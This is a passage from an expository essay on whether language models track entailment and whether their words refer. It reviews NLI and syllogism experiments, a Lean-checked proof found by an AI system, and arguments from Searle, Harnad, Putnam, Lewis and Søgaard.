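The bound does not undermine the 2022 theorems, because it concerns identifying what a speaker refers to, not learning entailments. A learner could get every entailment of "he has two cats" right and still be unable to tell which man a particular speaker meant. The bound also applies to people. Someone who finds the sentence on a scrap of paper cannot tell who "he" is either, and nobody would conclude that the person doesn't understand English. The result helps the sceptic's case because it shows that some facts about what speakers refer to are missing from their words altogether, so a system with no access to the surroundings cannot infer them. How many facts about reference are like this is an empirical question about how people talk and write, and the answer is probably different for a remark across a kitchen table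 than for an encyclopedia article.

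## Experiments on whether trained models track entailment

The theorems describe ideal learners with exact probabilities or unlimited queries. A trained network has neither, so only experiments can show whether it tracks entailment.

### Reading entailment off sentence probabilities

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues applied the 2022 test for Gricean speakers to real models. In logarithms, the test becomes a score made from four probabilities:

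score(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x stop) − log p(yy) + log p(y stop).

The last two terms cancel the effect of y's length. If speakers avoid redundancy, the score should be near zero when x entails y and higher when y adds information. After "John has at least two cats", the sentence "John has at least one cat" should score lower than "John has a tortoise".

The researchers tested the smallest and largest models from six families, from GPT-2 to Llama-2. They used sentence pairs from four collections, RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, which label whether the second sentence follows from the first. They also generated pairs that each isolate one kind of entailment: "and" and "or", "all" and "some", numbers, passives, and datives such as "Mary gave John a cat" and "Mary gave a cat to John". They used only the probabilities the models gave to texts, and never asked a model whether one sentence followed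 from another.

On all four collections, the score separated entailed pairs from the others better than chance or sentence length alone. But entailed sentences scored higher, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Passives, datives and quantifiers showed the same reversal, while "and", "or" and, mostly, numbers followed the original theory. Models that predicted web text better usually showed the reversed pattern more strongly on the four collections. In saved copies of Pythia-12b, the reversed score became more accurate as training went on, rising sharply on RTE, MNLI and WaNLI at around one billion tokens.

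Choosing the sign after seeing the results makes success easier, so the researchers also used a simple regression to fit the weights of the four terms. The fitted weights generally had the reversed signs and were smaller for the last two terms. Results were similar when the researchers left out contradictory pairs, which are easier to tell from entailed ones.

Merrill and colleagues think the theory is wrong about how people write. They searched books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers for sentences that followed from the five before them. The rate ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. A Gricean speaker would write such redundant sentences much less often, because a sentence of the same length that added something new could easily convey ten nats of information (about 14 bits), which would make it e¹⁰ times as likely to be written. The paper rounds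 the expected rate to 1 in 100,000, though it is closer to 1 in 22,000. Even the Wikipedia rate, about 1 in 400, is more than fifty times higher than that.

Of the redundant sentences they examined, 44% repeated something and 36% gave a summary or conclusion. Repetition for the sake of inattentive listeners does not seem to explain the reversal. The version of the test designed for such speakers should have restored the predicted direction, but the reversed score worked even better there. Their preferred explanation is that an argument makes its conclusion easier to process. A Wikipedia article, for instance, rules out one group of extinct animals after another before stating which group a fossil belongs to. If c(y | x) is the cost of y after x, the saving is Δ(x, y) = c(y) − c(y | x), and the score becomes

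score(x, y) = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y),

where E(x, y) is the value that the original theory predicts. Entailed sentences will score high if x often explains y and the saving is large enough. This is a sketch, and it does not yet predict which constructions go which way. Perhaps "John has a cat and a dog" is simply no help to anyone in reaching "John has a cat".

The score may also pick up sentence frequency, which is a simpler property than entailment. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that in RTE and MNLI, the second sentence tends to be more frequent than the first when it is entailed and less frequent when it is not. A common sentence is more probable after almost anything, which raises log p(xy). The last two terms should correct for this, but models are prone to copying, so they may give p(yy) a high value however rare y is. The experiment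 therefore shows that prediction brings in information correlated with entailment, but not how much of that information is about entailment itself.

### Artificial languages with fixed and shifting values

An invented language avoids this problem because the experimenter controls everything in the corpus. Wu, Merrill and colleagues built one in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) to test the 2021 result that a learner can emulate any language whose expressions have the same value in every context. Its formulas contain only T (true), F (false), "and", "or", "not" and brackets. The corpus consisted of 819 million equations between formulas with the same value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). T and F never stood alone on one side, so no equation gave a formula's value directly.

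The researchers trained two small networks from scratch, one to predict the next token, like GPT-2, and one to fill in masked tokens, like RoBERTa. They then trained a probe to predict from a network's internal states whether two new formulas had the same value. They also tested the networks without a probe, by checking whether the network assigned a higher probability to T or F in the gap of an equation such as (F or F) = (T and _). Each formula has the same value in every possible world, so two formulas with the same value entail each other.

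In a second version of the language, values depend on context, because "(not T)" also reverses every T in the expression it is joined to. The formula ((not T) or (T or F)) is true in the first language but false in the second, where the later T counts as false.

| Network and test | Fixed values | Context-dependent values |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token network, simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Next-token network, stronger probe | 100.0% | 82.5% |
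| Next-token network, filling the gap | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Masked-token network, simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Masked-token network, stronger probe | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| Masked-token network, filling the gap | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Probes on untrained networks stayed at chance, which is 50%, so the probes were not solving the formulas by themselves. Context made the task harder for the next-token network, but not impossible. Some of the averages combine very different scores. One of the five runs behind the 82.5% scored only about 50%.

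The corpus also had to contain enough evidence of what "=" means. With independently sampled equations, the simple probe on the next-token network stayed at chance. It reached 92.7% when the corpus also equated each formula with itself, and 98.8% when every equation appeared in reverse as well. Ordinary text is unlikely to follow these patterns so consistently.

For English, Wu and colleagues used reports of beliefs and desires. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true while "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, if she has never heard of his flight. But "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are either both true or both false. The researchers trained probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large to distinguish the two kinds of pair. With single clauses the probes were always right, but detecting a verb like "wants" was enough to classify the pairs. When each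 sentence contained both kinds of clause, so that the verb was no longer enough, accuracy fell to 50.4% and 51.0%. Comparing the sentences' vectors without a trained probe showed no reliable difference either.

Both models are now very old, so the result is only weak evidence about current ones. The labels also depend on more than entailment. Laos could have had a different official language, so "He speaks Lao" does not strictly entail the other sentence. A model needs a fact about Laos, as well as a grasp of "speaks", to treat the two sentences as equivalent.

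### Sentence pairs and their shortcuts

Most tests of inference show a model two sentences and ask whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Good scores on these tests, which once seemed to be direct evidence of semantic ability, can come partly from clues left by the people who wrote the pairs. In MNLI, for example, they often wrote contradictions by adding "not" or "never". Two groups of researchers found in 2018 that a classifier could do well above chance on popular collections without seeing the first sentence.

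*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) measured how much these clues still matter by deleting all the nouns from both sentences, so that "John has at least two cats" becomes "has at least two". On MNLI, the accuracy of an older model trained for the task fell only from 87.8% to about 73%. Chance is 33%, so the model kept 72% of its advantage over chance. Seven current and recent language models that answer without first writing out their reasoning kept 36% to 70%. On ANLI, whose sentences people wrote to fool strong models, the same seven kept only 14% to 29%. When the first sentence was removed, models still kept 26% to 51% of their advantage on MNLI.

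The models might also have managed this by memorising the test, so the researchers made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the second sentences, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions that ruled out the best-known clues. On the 148 items without those clues, all eight models in the study scored between 93% and 98%. OLMo 3 7B, a small model without posttraining, scored 94.6%. When nouns were removed from the items, every model kept more of its advantage on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not", the pattern reversed in all seven models tested this way. So the models use shortcuts when these are available, but they can also judge simple pairs correctly without them.

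However, the new items were easy. A single volunteer had checked the label of most items, and the researchers discarded any item whose label a volunteer disagreed with. On the original ANLI, the same models scored between 51% and 78%. None of them was among the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best models can do.

Familiarity with a subject can also help a model answer without drawing an inference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over chance. They found no sign that the models had memorised these questions. More likely, the models already knew the relevant biomedical facts, in which case a correct "yes" is no evidence that the passage supports the answer.

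### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism can be valid but have a false conclusion, as in "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", or be invalid but have a true one, as in "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers". People tend to reject the first kind of argument and accept the second. Earlier language models did much the same. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which models choosing between conclusions favoured the plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises.

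Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, half of them with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 99.6% of the time. It scored 100% on items where logic and believability agreed and 99.2% on items where they conflicted. Three other models' scores on those two groups differed by less than two points. Gemini also gave the same verdict on the real-word and invented-word versions of an argument 99.2% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B was right on only 52% of all items.

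Poddar and colleagues report that models score on average 10.8 points higher when logic and belief agree than when they conflict. They attribute this gap to belief bias, but their measure also reflects any tendency to answer "invalid". They count invented-word conclusions as unbelievable, so most of the items where logic and belief "agree" are invalid. Given their totals, a model that answered "invalid" to everything would score 78% on those items and 26% on the rest, a 52-point gap unrelated to belief. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap in the study at 47 points, accepted only 16% of valid arguments. This problem does not affect the best models, which were nearly perfect on both groups.

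The paper also concludes that the best models struggle with plausibility, because their answers matched believability only about 52% of the time. But the prompt asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Validity and believability agree on 51% of the items, so a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51%.

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a later competition with a more balanced design. The competition used 960 syllogisms, spread evenly over the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable, and penalised systems whose accuracy depended on believability.

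A model can give a correct verdict and still explain it badly. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether sets of syllogistic statements could all be true together and justified each answer. With ordinary words it got 255 of 256 verdicts right, but 16 of those had incorrect explanations. The paper takes this as a sign that the model is unreliable. The verdicts matter more for whether the model tracks entailment, because a person can also recognise a valid argument and then explain it badly. But the errors do make a model's explanation weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

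### A proof that a computer can check

Syllogisms are short, and their forms have been in textbooks for centuries. An unsolved mathematics problem is a much harder test, since no text contains the answer. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

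f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one variable must have an influence above a certain minimum. The minimum depends on how much the polynomial varies and on its degree (the largest number of variables multiplied together), but not on the total number of variables. They had already shown that, if the conjecture is true, quantum computers could not answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than ordinary computers need.

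The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

Lean checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a proof contains "if A then B" and "A", Lean will accept "B", whatever A and B are about. Replacing every defined term in the proof with an invented word, as in the syllogisms about blargs, would not change the result. Lean needs no connection to polynomials or quantum computers. A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what Aaronson and Ambainis meant, but that is separate from checking the proof.

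The shortcuts that work on sentence pairs are of little use here. The presence of a word like "not" doesn't indicate what the next step should be, and Lean rejects a proof if even one step is invalid. There are far too many possible sequences of steps for the system to have found anything but a very short proof by checking random guesses, so it must have been proposing valid or nearly valid steps much more often than chance. It is less clear how much of this was due to the model, because Aaronson does not know what role PSI's surrounding software played.

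The proof also demonstrates something slightly different from entailment as defined with John's cats. A mathematical theorem is true in every possible world, so by that definition every sentence entails it, including "John has no cats". But nobody could prove the conjecture from that sentence alone. The system derived it from mathematical assumptions, which is harder than recognising that one set of worlds contains another. A sceptic can accept all of this, because a derivation relates sentences to sentences.

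### Which entailments models track

The evidence is strongest for entailments that depend on logical form. The best models judge syllogisms almost perfectly even when the words are invented or the conclusion is absurd, and a model-based system can find long chains of valid steps that nobody had written down. For ordinary sentence pairs, it is well established that models can recognise simple entailments without the usual clues, but much less well established that they can do so reliably on difficult pairs. GPT-2 and BERT failed on reports of beliefs and desires, and it is still an open question whether current models do too.

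A model that registers a negation may still fail to use it, and tracking entailment requires both. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often wrongly complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". But they typically prefer "bird" less strongly than they do after "can fly". Disabling certain attention modules, which carry information between positions in the text, largely corrected this preference. The models had registered the "not", but shortcuts learned in pretraining outweighed it.

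It is hardest to establish whether models distinguish entailment from common knowledge. To conclude that whales walk from the premise that all mammals do, a model has to set aside a fact about whales, so success on such syllogisms is good evidence that it does not rely only on its beliefs about the actual world. But a model can solve these syllogisms from their form alone. Form is not enough to judge "Rex has a heart, so Rex has a kidney", because the model must separate what "heart" means from a fact about animals. Datasets like MNLI do not test this distinction systematically, and a model could do very well on them while treating entailments and factual connections alike.

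## Why knowing the entailments may leave reference open

A sceptic can accept all the evidence about entailment and still hold that language models relate words only to other words. The best-known arguments for this view are John Searle's Chinese room, Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, David Lewis's complaint about a kind of linguistics, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus thought experiment. They reach different conclusions, and none specifies exactly what remains open once a system has all the entailments. A more exact argument involves swapping possible worlds, and then the objects in them, while leaving every text unchanged.

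### The room, the dictionary, the notation and the octopus

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program like Schank's could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story.

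Searle imagines himself in a locked room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for handing out some Chinese symbols in response to others, identifying them only by shape. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

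One reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still know no Chinese. The part of him that speaks English would know that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, but the part that handles Chinese would know only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".

The Chinese part therefore lacks recognition, the most demanding kind of access. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) objects that the man in the room already realises he is dealing with a language and that some of the symbols stand for things in the world he lives in. If so, a person can recognise that symbols refer without understanding them. The man also starts with knowledge that a program would somehow have to acquire.

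Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle says that the camera's signals would reach him as more Chinese symbols, and he would not know that they came from a camera. Models that use software tools are in a similar position. If such a model deletes a file and then cannot open it, it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete", but van Duijn and colleagues point out that this feedback reaches the model mostly as text. Searle is persuasive about what he would know inside the robot, but less persuasive about reference, which might depend on where the symbols come from even if nobody inside the robot knows.

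Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding or, more broadly, for intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how the interpretation of a system's internal symbols could be intrinsic to the system rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese.

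Harnad is more optimistic than Searle. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle's criticism covers neural networks as well as programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, while Harnad's covers only the rule-based programs. Harnad also proposed a hybrid system as a solution, in which neural networks help connect symbols with perception. On his view, a machine could in principle have meaningful states, but a dictionary alone would not provide them.

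Some linguists of the 1960s gave the meaning of a sentence by translating it into a system of "semantic markers", which Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, called "Markerese". He objected that someone could know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true. A Latin translation would explain the meaning just as well. A vector inside a language model might be another such notation. It could be very useful for predicting which sentences go together without specifying what would make any of them true.

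Bender and Koller's 2020 argument is about language models themselves. Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and then impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander needs help to fend off a bear, because it has never had access to anything the words are about. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the speaker's communicative intent, and conclude that a system cannot learn this relation from form alone.

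The octopus example has turned out to be a poor prediction of how language models behave. The octopus fails because the two islanders had never discussed bears, whereas language models are trained on a large part of the web, which includes plenty of text about them. But a model's good advice about bears does not refute Bender and Koller, who could say that the reader supplies its meaning. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

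A system could satisfy some of these critics but not others. If a robot's camera connected its symbol for "cat" to cats, Harnad might consider the symbol grounded. Searle would still deny that the robot understood it, and Bender and Koller would ask whether the robot could work out what a speaker meant to convey.

Searle later turned his argument into a short proof with the premise that syntax, the arrangement of forms, is not sufficient for semantics. The lecture notes *Searle*, from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville (SIUE), call this premise a logical truth because the same syntax can have infinitely many interpretations. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) treats it as an empirical claim that may turn out to be false.

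They can both be right, because the premise can mean two things. If a set of forms has many interpretations, it follows logically that the forms alone do not determine one. Whether a physical system trained on those forms ends up with more than forms is an empirical question.

### Turning John's cats into dogs

The speakers from the proofs about entailment show how many interpretations a text can have. If a world specifies how many cats and how many dogs John has, with at most three of each, there are sixteen worlds. We can pair each world with the one that has the two numbers swapped, so the world with three cats and one dog goes with the world with one cat and three dogs.

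In an imagined second community, every speaker has the swapped belief but writes exactly the same texts. When someone in the first community thinks that John has three cats, they write "John has three cats". Their counterpart in the second thinks that John has three dogs and writes the same words. Both are sincere, because the word "cat" stands for dogs in the second community.

| Sentence | When it is true in the first community | When it is true in the second community |
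|---|---|---|
| John has at least one cat | John has at least one cat | John has at least one dog |
| John has at least two cats | John has at least two cats | John has at least two dogs |
| John has more cats than dogs | John has more cats than dogs | John has more dogs than cats |
| John has no cats | John has no cats | John has no dogs |

Write π(w) for the world paired with w, and p′ for probabilities in the second community. By construction, p′(π(w)) = p(w) and p′(z | π(w)) = p(z | w) for every text z. The probability of a text in the second community is therefore

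p′(z) = Σ p′(π(w)) · p′(z | π(w)) = Σ p(w) · p(z | w) = p(z).

The swap only relabels the terms of the sum, and it preserves every entailment. If the worlds where x is true are a subset of the worlds where y is true, replacing each world with its partner keeps the first set inside the second. "John has at least two cats" therefore entails "John has at least one cat" in both communities, so a learner who knows every entailment still cannot tell which community wrote the text.

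Any other one-to-one mapping of worlds also preserves the entailments. In the earlier example of four worlds that specify only the number of cats, we can swap zero cats with three and one with two. "John has at least two cats" is then true when he has at most one, and "John has at least one cat" is true when he has at most two. The first sentence still entails the second.

Surrounding text such as "cats purr" and "dogs bark" need not reveal the swap. The worlds include those facts too, so the swap can cover the other words. If "cats" stands for dogs and "purr" stands for barking in the second community, its members write "cats purr" because they believe that dogs bark.

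A more realistic theory of speakers doesn't help either. Gricean speakers weigh information against effort. The effort stays the same because the words do. The information depends on which worlds the listener considers possible and how probable the listener thinks they are, so it also stays the same if we apply the swap to the listeners' beliefs as well as the speakers'.

The community of liars in the earlier proofs posed a similar problem, but a learner could dismiss it by assuming that people are mostly honest. That assumption doesn't help here, because everyone in both communities is honest. More text wouldn't help either, because each text has exactly the same probability in both communities.

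A learner could tell whether "cat" stands for cats or dogs if it had some prior knowledge of what people believe. Suppose it knew that most speakers think John has three cats and no dogs, and it found that most of them write "John has three cats and no dogs". It could then reject the hypothesis that "cat" stands for dogs. The result is therefore consistent with the general theorem of 2022, which treats the speakers' habits as fixed. But the learner would have to get this knowledge from outside the text, or find some other reason to prefer one assignment of beliefs.

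### Swapping John and Mary

Suppose a model somehow acquired the right truth conditions for every sentence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued around 1980 that even this would leave open what the words refer to.

The smallest example has two people, John and Mary, and one predicate, "has a cat". There are four possible worlds, since each person either has a cat or doesn't. On the usual interpretation, "John" stands for John, "Mary" stands for Mary, and in each world "has a cat" stands for the set of people who have one. The alternative interpretation makes "John" stand for Mary and "Mary" stand for John. To compensate, it makes "has a cat" apply to each person exactly when the *other* has one.

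| World | "has a cat", usual interpretation | "has a cat", swapped interpretation | "John has a cat", on both | "Mary has a cat", on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a cat | John and Mary | John and Mary | true | true |
| Only John has a cat | John | Mary | true | false |
| Only Mary has a cat | Mary | John | false | true |
| Neither has a cat | nobody | nobody | false | false |

In the world where only John has a cat, "John has a cat" is true on both interpretations. On the swapped one, "John" refers to Mary, and "has a cat" applies to anyone whose companion has a cat, which includes Mary in this world. The two interpretations also agree on the sentence's truth value in the other three worlds. "Someone has a cat" keeps its truth conditions too, because the swap doesn't change how many people the predicate applies to.

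The method works for any number of objects. For a relation such as "taught", one applies the swap to both members of every pair. Putnam reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" stood for cherries and "mat" for trees in the actual world, yet the sentence kept the same truth value in every possible world.

This argument supports the sceptical claim only as it applies to words and objects, because swapping John and Mary doesn't change how sentences relate to states of affairs. The loss may also seem small, since two people who interpreted their words in these two ways would agree on whether each sentence is true in every situation. Only the world swap puts truth conditions in doubt as well.

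### What could rule out the swaps

The world swap proves that a system with only text cannot learn whether "cat" stands for cats or dogs. It doesn't follow that the word stands for neither when the system uses it. To conclude that, the sceptic must also assume that only the statistics of text fix what a model's words are about.

The same distinction matters for tracking. Suppose a model has an internal state that varies with how many "cats" a text says John has. If the text comes from the first community, the state varies with the number of cats the writers believe he has. If it comes from the second, the state varies with the number of dogs they believe he has. The model might be unable to distinguish these cases, but in both, its state varies with something beyond the words.

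Putnam was writing about people. He supposed that we had a theory of the world that agreed with every observation anyone could make. If words refer in whatever way makes the theory true, a great many schemes of reference qualify, including the swapped ones. He therefore rejected the view that our words correspond to a world entirely independent of how we describe it, though he did not conclude that they refer to nothing. A sceptic who uses the argument only against language models has to say what fixes reference for people and why models lack it.

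Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, use possible worlds to answer this question. In their framework, people reach claims about the world through either text or experience, while a model has only the text. A user then interprets the model's output as a set of propositions. They conclude that models "circumvent" the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. However, the framework assigns interpretation to the user from the start, so it cannot show that the output would have no meaning without a user. Their conclusion is also compatible with the model's words referring to things, as long as that reference comes from people.

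Causation is the most obvious candidate for what fixes the reference of people's words. Cats cause people to say "cat", and John's sister calls him "John" because of her dealings with him, not with Mary. Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory", because the word "causes" can itself be reinterpreted. On the swapped interpretation, "John causes people to say 'John'" is still true, because "John" stands for Mary and "causes" stands for a relation that holds between Mary and those utterances.

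Lewis answered in 1984 that this misunderstands the causal theory. The theory requires causation itself to connect the word to the thing, rather than some sentence about causation to be true, and Mary did not cause people to say "John". The causal connection holds however people interpret the word "cause", just as a rope can hold a boat however people interpret the word "rope". This seems right, so the permutation argument fails against anyone who has an independent reason to think that causation fixes reference.

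Lewis preferred a different constraint. He held that some properties are more "natural" than others, in that they reflect real similarities between things, and that the correct interpretation tends to assign natural properties to predicates. Having a cat is a more natural property than having a companion who has one, so this constraint favors the usual interpretation of "has a cat". Putnam could object that "natural" is just another word to reinterpret, but Lewis could reply as he did about "causes".

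If Lewis is right, naturalness should help a language model as much as it helps a person, since it is a feature of properties, not of speakers. But it helps little with the world swap. Dogs are as natural a kind as cats, so naturalness cannot settle which of them a community calls "cats". Causation can settle this, because only one of the two kinds prompted the community to write what it did. The sceptic might still deny that this causal connection extends to a model trained only on the writing.

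### Meaning without reference

Other philosophers and computer scientists accept that models may lack reference but deny that this matters. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice, a prime number or a quark directly, and some meaningful words seem to stand for nothing. People still understand such words through their relations to other words, and a model can learn those relations from text.

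This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every meaningful word needs its own connection to perception. It is weaker for "cat". The word has the same role in both communities above, with the same inferences and associations, but it applies to cats in one and dogs in the other. If role were all there is to meaning, the word would mean the same in both. Piantadosi and Hill say only that meaning lies *largely* in conceptual role, which leaves room for something else to account for the difference, but the sceptic is asking about that other part of meaning.

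The philosopher Robert Brandom holds a more radical view, inferentialism, which explains meaning by the norms that govern inferences in a community. These norms determine what someone who says "John has three cats" is committed to, and what would entitle them to say it. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) propose inferentialism as the right theory of meaning for language models. Because Brandom treats the norms of language as more basic than the contents of minds, the proposal avoids the question of whether models have intentions.

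Arai and Tsugawa reject truth-conditional semantics for language models because truth, for a model, is relative to its training data. On a truth-conditional theory, a model's output would then have no meaning, which they find counterintuitive. A sceptic would accept that conclusion, so the argument will persuade only people who already think the output means something.

Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for models, based partly on training with human ratings. But if everybody who rated a model's answers believed that John had two cats, "John has two cats" could count as true by consensus when he had none. Truth by consensus is therefore not the relation to states of affairs that the sceptic says is missing. They also acknowledge a significant tension between Brandom's theory and the way models process language, through numerical operations below the level of words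 and rules.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, go further and deny that words refer, even in human speech. They hold that people refer, using words together with their intentions and internal models of the world. They reject the view that a word refers through a chain of uses leading back to a thing, which others have used to argue that models' words refer. Such a chain might work for a name like "Peano", but it is hard to say what thing the chain for "democracy" would lead back to, or where "here" is when a language model writes it.

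In another of their examples, John and James are hunting each other. John may have chased James athletically but not skilfully, while James chased John skilfully but not athletically. The argument is that no single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so the sentences reflect how people think about the chase and not a ready-made event in the world. A defender of reference could answer that there were two chases, or that one event can be skilful as a chase by James but unskilful as a chase by John.

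They think models lack the mental structures through which people refer, but they credit models with something weaker, called aboutness. On this view, a model's summary of a physics article is about electrons, even though neither the model nor its words refer to them. Aboutness is supposed to let people call the summary true or false.

Aboutness probably cannot do this without bringing reference back. Baggio and Murphy worry that, if a model's words mean nothing, "Peano taught in Bologna" will be false only because of how readers interpret it. But they also hold that a model's output can be true or false only relative to the judgments of our own language capacity, which seems to make its truth depend on readers after all. If the sentence is about Peano independently of any reader, something must make it about him rather than somebody else. The permutation argument raises the question of what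 that is, whether we call the relation reference or aboutness.

### Søgaard's six positions

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist and philosopher, sorts the debate by two questions: whether models grasp relations between words, and what, if anything, connects their words to things. He finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth.

| Position | Relations between words | What connects words to things | Examples of defenders |
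|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All syntax | No | Nothing | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2. Inference only | Yes | Nothing | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3. Internal structure | Yes | A match between the model's representations and representations of the world | Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4. Communicative chains | Yes | Links to people's uses of the words | Cappelen and Dever |
| 5. Chatbots only | Yes | Links to people, but only after training on their feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
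| 6. Both causes | Yes | Internal structure and external links | Søgaard (2025) |

Søgaard argues against the first position that models are too small to memorise most of their training data, so they cannot be drawing all their inferences from memory. He suspects that people who say "all syntax" really hold the second position. That diagnosis fits Searle poorly, because Searle grants the machine perfect answers and still insists that its understanding is "zero". He denies that producing the right answers amounts to any kind of semantics.

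Søgaard uses evidence from translation to argue against the second position. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples, by training word vectors on each language separately and then finding the mapping that best lines up the two sets. If this mapping puts "dog" next to the German "Hund", the two words must occupy similar places in their languages. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or relations between words.

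Similar vectors for "dog" and "Hund" do not establish that a language model has access to what the words refer to. The vectors could be similar because English and German speakers draw similar inferences with the two words, so a sceptic can treat the match as one more relation between words. Matches between a language model's vectors and those of a system trained on images are better evidence of reference. Søgaard calls this kind of match "weak" reference because it connects words to a representation of the world and not to the world itself.

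The third position also faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If all we know about a collection of things is that it has a certain structure, we know almost nothing except how many things there are, because we can always define relations on them that produce the structure. Søgaard replies that the structure in a language model is not arbitrary, because the measure of distance between its vectors is fixed, and that a model of the world must by definition consist of interpretable relations.

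This rules out the most artificial matches, but it doesn't solve the case of the cats and dogs. Suppose we train the same network twice from the same starting weights, once on each community's texts. If the two sets of texts are identical, the resulting models will be too. Any method that matches a model's vectors to pictures will then pair "cat" with the same pictures for both, so it will be wrong about at least one community. Requiring interpretability doesn't help either, because someone still has to supply the interpretation.

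Søgaard objects that the fourth position is too generous. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same links to people's writing as a good model, and it would be odd to credit it with understanding. The objection works against links as a test of *understanding*, but it is weaker if the question is only whether the model's words have reference, since a parrot that repeats "John" might still be producing John's name.

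Against the fifth position, Søgaard imagines a model already so good at conversation that further training to make it a chatbot changes none of its weights. The position implies that only the chatbot's words refer, even though the two models are identical. Copies of both could circulate on the internet, distinguishable only by their history. Søgaard finds this absurd, but people accept similar differences elsewhere. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. Since his own sixth position also lets external causes contribute to reference, it may also imply that some identical models differ in reference.

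An advantage of the sixth position is that different words may get their reference in different ways. Søgaard suggests that internal structure is the natural basis for colour words and communicative chains for proper names, but he does not say what happens when the two disagree. For the models trained on the two communities' texts, internal structure gives "cat" the same referent in both, while the chains lead back to cats for one model and dogs for the other. "Cat" is neither a proper name nor a colour word, so his examples do not settle which basis should prevail.

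## Whether a model's words refer because people's words do

The texts about John's pets don't show whether "cat" stands for cats or dogs. Externalists about reference think people are often in a similar position with their own words. On their view, those words still refer, because reference depends partly on the words' history and the speakers' surroundings. If so, a language model's words might refer because it learned them from people whose words already did.

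### Peano, water and beech trees

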